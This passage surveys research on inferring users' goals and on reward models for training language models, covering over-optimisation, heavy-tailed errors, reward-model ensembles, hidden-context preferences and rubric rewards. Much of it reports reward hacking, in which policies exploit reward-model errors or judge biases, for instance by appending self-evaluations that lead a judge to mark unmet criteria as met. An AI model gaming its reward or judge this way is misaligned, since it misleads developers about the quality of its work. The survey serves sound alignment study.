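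Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on ten simulated shoppers and on four users of a simulated household robot. With one language model, GPT-4.1-mini, GOOD scored 80% on shopping, compared with 76% for a system that acted on the whole conversation without listing goals. On the household tasks, GOOD scored 66% and the other system scored 32%. A language model gave these scores, but human raters also preferred GOOD, by 63% to 44% on the household tasks. A simpler version of GOOD, which asks the language model for the most likely set of goals, did better than the version that uses contests at shopping but worse at housework.

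GOOD learns only from conversation. BALI, which Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, also learns from what the person does. For example, someone who asks for a healthy breakfast and then fetches oats and fruit probably wants fruit oatmeal or a parfait. After each action, a language model revises the list of possible dishes, scores how well each fits, and removes those that no longer fit. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and chooses an action that suits the likely dishes.

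BALI can also ask a question, which it does when

H > C × ln n

where n is the number of candidate dishes, H is the entropy of its belief (a measure of uncertainty that reaches ln n when all the candidates are equally likely), and C is the cost of interrupting. C is highest just after a question and then falls. The rule matters because timing is difficult: *MindZero* (2026) points out that an assistant which waits too long to infer a goal gives little help, while one that commits too early may help with the wrong goal and have to change course.

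In 967 simulated meals of about 23 steps each, BALI averaged 4.9 mistakes per meal without asking questions, while GOOD averaged 13.4. When BALI could ask questions, it averaged 4.1 mistakes with the same small language model and 3.1 with a larger one, and it asked about two questions per meal.

### A goal the language model never proposes

A learner with a fixed hypothesis space can't add a goal that was left out at the start. These systems can add one at any time, so if a shopper mentions an allergy, a goal that accounts for it will probably be on the list after the next round. Goals that the person doesn't think to mention and the language model doesn't propose are harder to handle, because they have a probability of zero until something prompts the model to add them.

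The weights may not show that anything is wrong. In GOOD, a wrong set of goals can win three contests against sets that are even further from the truth, just as the less wrong of two hypotheses about a fair coin can beat the other. The language model prevents this only if it rates both sets as unlikely. BALI measures its uncertainty only over the dishes on its list. If it gives one of ten candidates 91% and the rest 1% each, H is only 22% of its maximum. BALI then asks a question only if C is below 0.22, even if the person wants a dish that isn't on the list.

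Ghose and colleagues also ran their simulations with the list of all 30 possible recipes supplied. GOOD's mistakes fell from 13.4 to 5.0 and BALI's from 4.9 to 1.9. Without the list, the true recipe was already among BALI's top three guesses 98% of the time, so the list must have helped mostly in some way other than supplying missing goals, perhaps by ruling out distracting alternatives. The simulations were not a hard test of whether language models overlook things that people want. The recipes were dishes such as pastas, stews and salads, which any language model would suggest. Another model had written the simulated diners' preferences, and in GOOD's tests a single model wrote both the assistant's questions and the user's answers.

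*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) avoids the problem by assumption, though for hypotheses about the world rather than about goals. It argues that a robot can gradually close the gaps in its model if its language model is "perfect", meaning among other things that it produces the correct hypothesis within a finite number of attempts.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, instead plan for the language model to fail. Their robot arm helps a person who is steering it with a joystick. It collects suggested goals from many separate calls to a language model and estimates how complete the collection is:

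coverage = 1 − (number of goals suggested exactly once ÷ total number of suggestions)

The robot stops collecting suggestions once it has sampled 95% of the language model's range, and in practice it drops the goals that came up only once. The model's range may differ from the range of things people want. If the robot stops after 40 suggestions, a goal that the model suggests 1% of the time has only a 6% chance of having come up at least twice, however much the person at the joystick wants it.

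The safeguard comes afterwards. If the person steers more than 90 degrees away from what the robot would do for every goal on its list, the robot stops helping, returns full control, and tells the language model which goals failed before asking for more. This test is lenient. On a flat table, three goals in evenly spaced directions put every possible push within 60 degrees of at least one of them, so the robot would never conclude that a goal was missing. As with Milli and colleagues' test for missing features, a longer list makes a gap harder to detect.

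This robot's mistakes do little harm, though, because its movements make up only a tenth of the combined motion and the person can always override it. In a study with 12 people, it reduced the time they spent steering, and 11 of them preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering without help. Someone whose goal is never on the list has to do most of the work but can still finish the task.

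## Reward models for language models

GOOD and BALI keep a short list of goals written as sentences, but developers who train language models usually keep a single hypothesis about what people want, in the form of a reward model. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's judgements to score responses to prompts. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. Researchers call the language model the policy, and the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

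### One reward function from many comparisons

People usually give their judgements by comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. To learn from these choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the scores r(A) and r(B) determine how often people prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the noisily rational model of human choice with two options and β fixed at 1. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the predicted probability that a person picks A is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

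Each setting of a reward model's weights gives a different reward function, so the functions that a network of a given size can represent form a hypothesis space. A larger network takes the same text as input but can represent more functions of it. Ordinary training keeps only one of these functions.

Training a reward model selects one reward function and discards others that can fit the data equally well. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then trained each copy five times on the same human judgements. At the largest model size, the 25 reward models predicted people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But given the same 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs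 scored different summaries highest more than half the time. The models' scores differed more after a policy was trained against one of them, because the policy moved towards responses unlike those that people had compared.

### Larger reward models

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score from a reward model keeps rising while its responses get worse. To measure this cheaply, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model.

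They then optimised against each small model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which for best-of-n sampling they took to be ln n − (n − 1)/n. Write d for the square root of this divergence. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

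gold score = a × d − b × d²

For best-of-n sampling, the change in gold score is a × d − b × d², where d is the policy's distance from its starting point. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last term was b × d × ln d. In that formula, a was about the same for every reward model, while b fell steadily as the reward models got larger, so the policy could move further before the gold score declined, and the score reached a higher peak.

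"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline in response quality under heavy optimization mainly to responses outside the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may score longer answers higher without limit. Training on more comparisons between responses helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

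A broader hypothesis space therefore helped here, whereas the fifty extra inputs slowed the regression learner. The small networks were too simple to imitate the gold model, and the added capacity corrected that. But the gold model had the same design as the networks trained to imitate it. A bigger network may not match what people want as closely as it matched the gold model, and Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between people's labels and their real intentions.

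Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in these methods too, and finds that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

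More recent work asks how much the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the policy's average gain in true reward satisfies

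gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can mention at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. It can therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones it has seen, and the largest of m normal draws grows only like √(2 ln m). A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons should allow only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

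They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose linearly with √(ln M), which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M). The experiment supports the formula better than it supports the explanation. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about responses that nobody compared, but the tests used new prompts, where a reward model is useful only if it generalises.

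A reward model also goes out of date as the policy changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model throughout training, using the policy's internal activations as an extra input. This raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, by 5.2% to 8.0%. But the updates use no new human judgements. The method labels the response that the reward model scored highest as better than the one it scored lowest, so there is no obvious way to correct a mistake that the reward model makes consistently.

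### What the best of n selects for

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error to every score, also with standard deviation 1. Another scores 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly, but a fault adds at least 1,000 points to the score of the remaining one, whatever its quality. Each doubling in the size of a fault makes it four times rarer. The table shows the average true quality of the response each model scores highest.

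| Responses to choose from | Perfect reward model | Normal errors | Rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The model with normal errors ranks 75% of random pairs of responses correctly, and the model with rare errors ranks 99.9% correctly. Any ordinary test of accuracy would favour the model with rare errors, which also does better when choosing among 10 or 100 responses. But among 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the fault, in which case the model picks a response that triggers it. Among 10,000, the model almost certainly picks such a response, which is on average no better than one chosen at random.

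With normal errors, the search is divided between finding good responses and finding overrated ones. Gao and colleagues prove that a response's expected quality is then its score multiplied by

variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

which is one half in this example. The best of 100 has an average score of about 3.5 and an average quality of about 1.8. The score is too optimistic, but quality never falls as the score rises. Since the gold score did fall in their experiments, independent normal errors cannot be the whole explanation.

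### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The rare faults in the example are heavy-tailed, and normal errors are light-tailed. To limit over-optimisation, developers usually train the policy to maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this KL penalty may fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can get an enormous average score with almost no divergence. In the example, one response in a billion gains a million points or more. A policy that writes such responses once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 100 points on average with a KL divergence of only about 0.001. If the errors were worth a billion points or more, it could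 gain 1,000 points on average by writing such responses once in a million times, with a divergence of about 0.00002. If scores instead had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.001 could raise the average by at most 0.045.

Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy's responses are essentially no better than the starting policy's. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. They acknowledge that quality and error do not seem to be independent in practice.

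The scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. If a policy had used the best text from an automated search for very high scores in 1% of its outputs, it would have gained less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. The theorem about heavy tails shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. A bound on the score rules out this failure, but it does not stop the policy from exploiting smaller errors.

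Even with ordinary errors, a penalty may do less than intended. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It changed how far the policy moved, but not the gold score at any given distance.

### The size of the policy is a separate question

The policy and the reward model are both neural networks, so the effects of enlarging them are easy to confuse. A larger reward model can represent more reward functions, which may bring its scores closer to what people want. Enlarging the policy expands the range of behaviors it can produce without changing how the reward model scores them.

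In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) proves that adding policies to a set can never reduce the proxy's worst overestimate of true reward, because the larger set still contains whichever policy was worst in the smaller one. The proof does not establish which policy training will find. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same.

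A policy that moves further from its starting point also doesn't necessarily exploit more errors. In one of Wahi's examples, a policy starts by choosing among three worthless outputs with equal probability, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of 1. Moving to 70% on the first output and 15% on each of the others produces a KL divergence of 0.28 and lowers the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the second output to 40% and lowering the third by the same amount produces a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the average overestimate to 0.40.

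Wahi also calculates an example with five possible outputs and a starting true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare, bad outputs, best-of-n sampling first raises the true reward to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. When the proxy overrates a bad output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. Restricting the policy to changes along a single dimension doesn't prevent this, and one such policy ends with a true reward of 0.04.

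### Keeping several reward models

If many reward functions fit the comparisons, a developer can keep a few of them instead of one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest (a form of the worst-case rule), or the average minus a multiple of the variance. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In some tests, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate how often people disagree.

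In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than those of single models, by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. With noise, the plain average still over-optimised, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation and needed only a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered its performance.

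Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit summaries, the policy's output beat the starting policy's 90% of the time when the ensemble members came from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when they shared one, and 85.3% with a single reward model. These win rates are based on the scores of a larger reward model trained on the same data, which may share some of the smaller models' errors.

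Combining the scores required deciding where each model's zero lies, as worst-case planning did for Rob. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so each model's zero is arbitrary and the lowest of five scores may mean nothing. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the zero by penalising pairs of scores whose sum was far from zero.

Their ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting errors that all the members shared. When they trained a chatbot to be helpful, it wrote about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human data. The preferred and rejected answers in that data contained lists equally often, so people had shown no overall preference for them. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality, and lost many of their numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy.

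An ensemble can reveal uncertainty only where its members disagree, and far from the training data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the one the true reward would produce, but that if the members share a bias, it approaches the one their biased average would produce.

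Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much each extra reward model adds. If J models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging J reward models with pairwise correlation ρ gives the same variance as averaging J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. In tests of real reward models, a group of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, a thousand models would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

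Disagreement among the models does not reveal an error they all share. Suppose every model overrates lists by two points. The scores would be the same if lists really were two points better, so no calculation based only on the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. A developer needs outside evidence about quality, but any noise in that evidence looks like an error that all the models share.

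They also tested five reward models on 120 school maths problems, each with 32 candidate answers. Averaging the five models' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single model did (95% interval, 0.3 to 5.8). More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve on the average. The language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so good ones were unusually hard to find.

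### Judgements that depend on something hidden

An ensemble contains several reward functions, but each gives a response one score, as if everyone wanted the same thing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of "hidden context", which is information that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who they are or what instructions they received.

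One example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications and could mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose 1 unit of value when it mentions the grant, while the other 20% are poorer and gain 20. Mentioning the grant has an average value of 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores leaving it out higher. If the poorer students gained only 2, leaving it out would be right, because mentioning it would have an average value of −0.4. The comparisons would be identical in both cases because they show which response each person prefers but not by how much, so no method can always recover the average value from them.

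Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of random pairs ranks each response by its Borda count, the average probability that people prefer it to another response. This is a known voting rule under which people can gain by misreporting their preferences. The Borda count gives less weight to strong preferences than an average of utilities would. That can harm a minority with a lot at stake, but it can also protect everyone else from a few people with extreme views.

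Their remedy is a richer model of people. The reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The spread represents disagreement between contexts, so it need not shrink as comparisons accumulate. A Bayesian's uncertainty about a single true reward function would.

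They tested this on a dataset in which people judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion people had used. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgements alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness judgements alone and 0.53 for both together, so the method detected that this information was missing.

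Mixing the two kinds of judgement also made reward models score harmful answers above harmless ones for some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The next table includes a version of the method that assigns a probability to each score in a fixed set. The cautious version ranks each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution.

| Reward model | Judgements used | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
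|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions helped only when they were used cautiously. These figures cover only the reward models' preferences between prepared answers, and a policy trained against those models might find other errors. Such caution also suits some disagreements better than others. Students disagree about whether the chatbot should mention the grant, so a rule that avoids contested responses could make it leave the grant out.

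### Rubrics

A developer can also use a less expressive hypothesis space. In rubric-based training, someone writes a list of criteria for each prompt, a language model judges whether a response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Like the cup-carrying robot's reward, this is a weighted sum of named features, and people can read the list and object to it. The reward also lies between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy-tailed errors.

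But a rubric cannot distinguish responses that meet the same criteria. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as lossy compression and gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. If the criteria for medical advice are naming the main side effects and recommending a doctor, a response can meet both and still frighten the patient out of taking a medicine they need.

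Results from 2026 show that rubrics do not prevent reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what people want. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training with the usual method while tracking quality with a measure not used in training, and concludes that policies exploit rubric rewards in practice. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a finding that policies learned to satisfy a rubric's literal wording while the overall quality of their responses fell. Policies can also exploit the judge. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier researchers saw models add long evaluations of their own work, which led the judge to mark unmet criteria as met.

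Such biases are hard to study because several usually act together. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore add known biases to a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit each one. A rubric that people can read is evidently not enough to make a reward safe to maximise, though none of this work shows whether policies exploit rubrics less than they exploit ordinary reward models.

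*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a policy cannot easily succeed with a fixed template. If all the criteria have equal weight and the same number remain each time, a response's average score over these shorter lists equals its score on the full list. Dropout therefore doesn't change which responses are best on average, although it may change which ones training finds. It also cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote down. *RubricArmor* instead repairs defects in the rubric before training, which can help with a missing criterion only if the repair process detects the omission.
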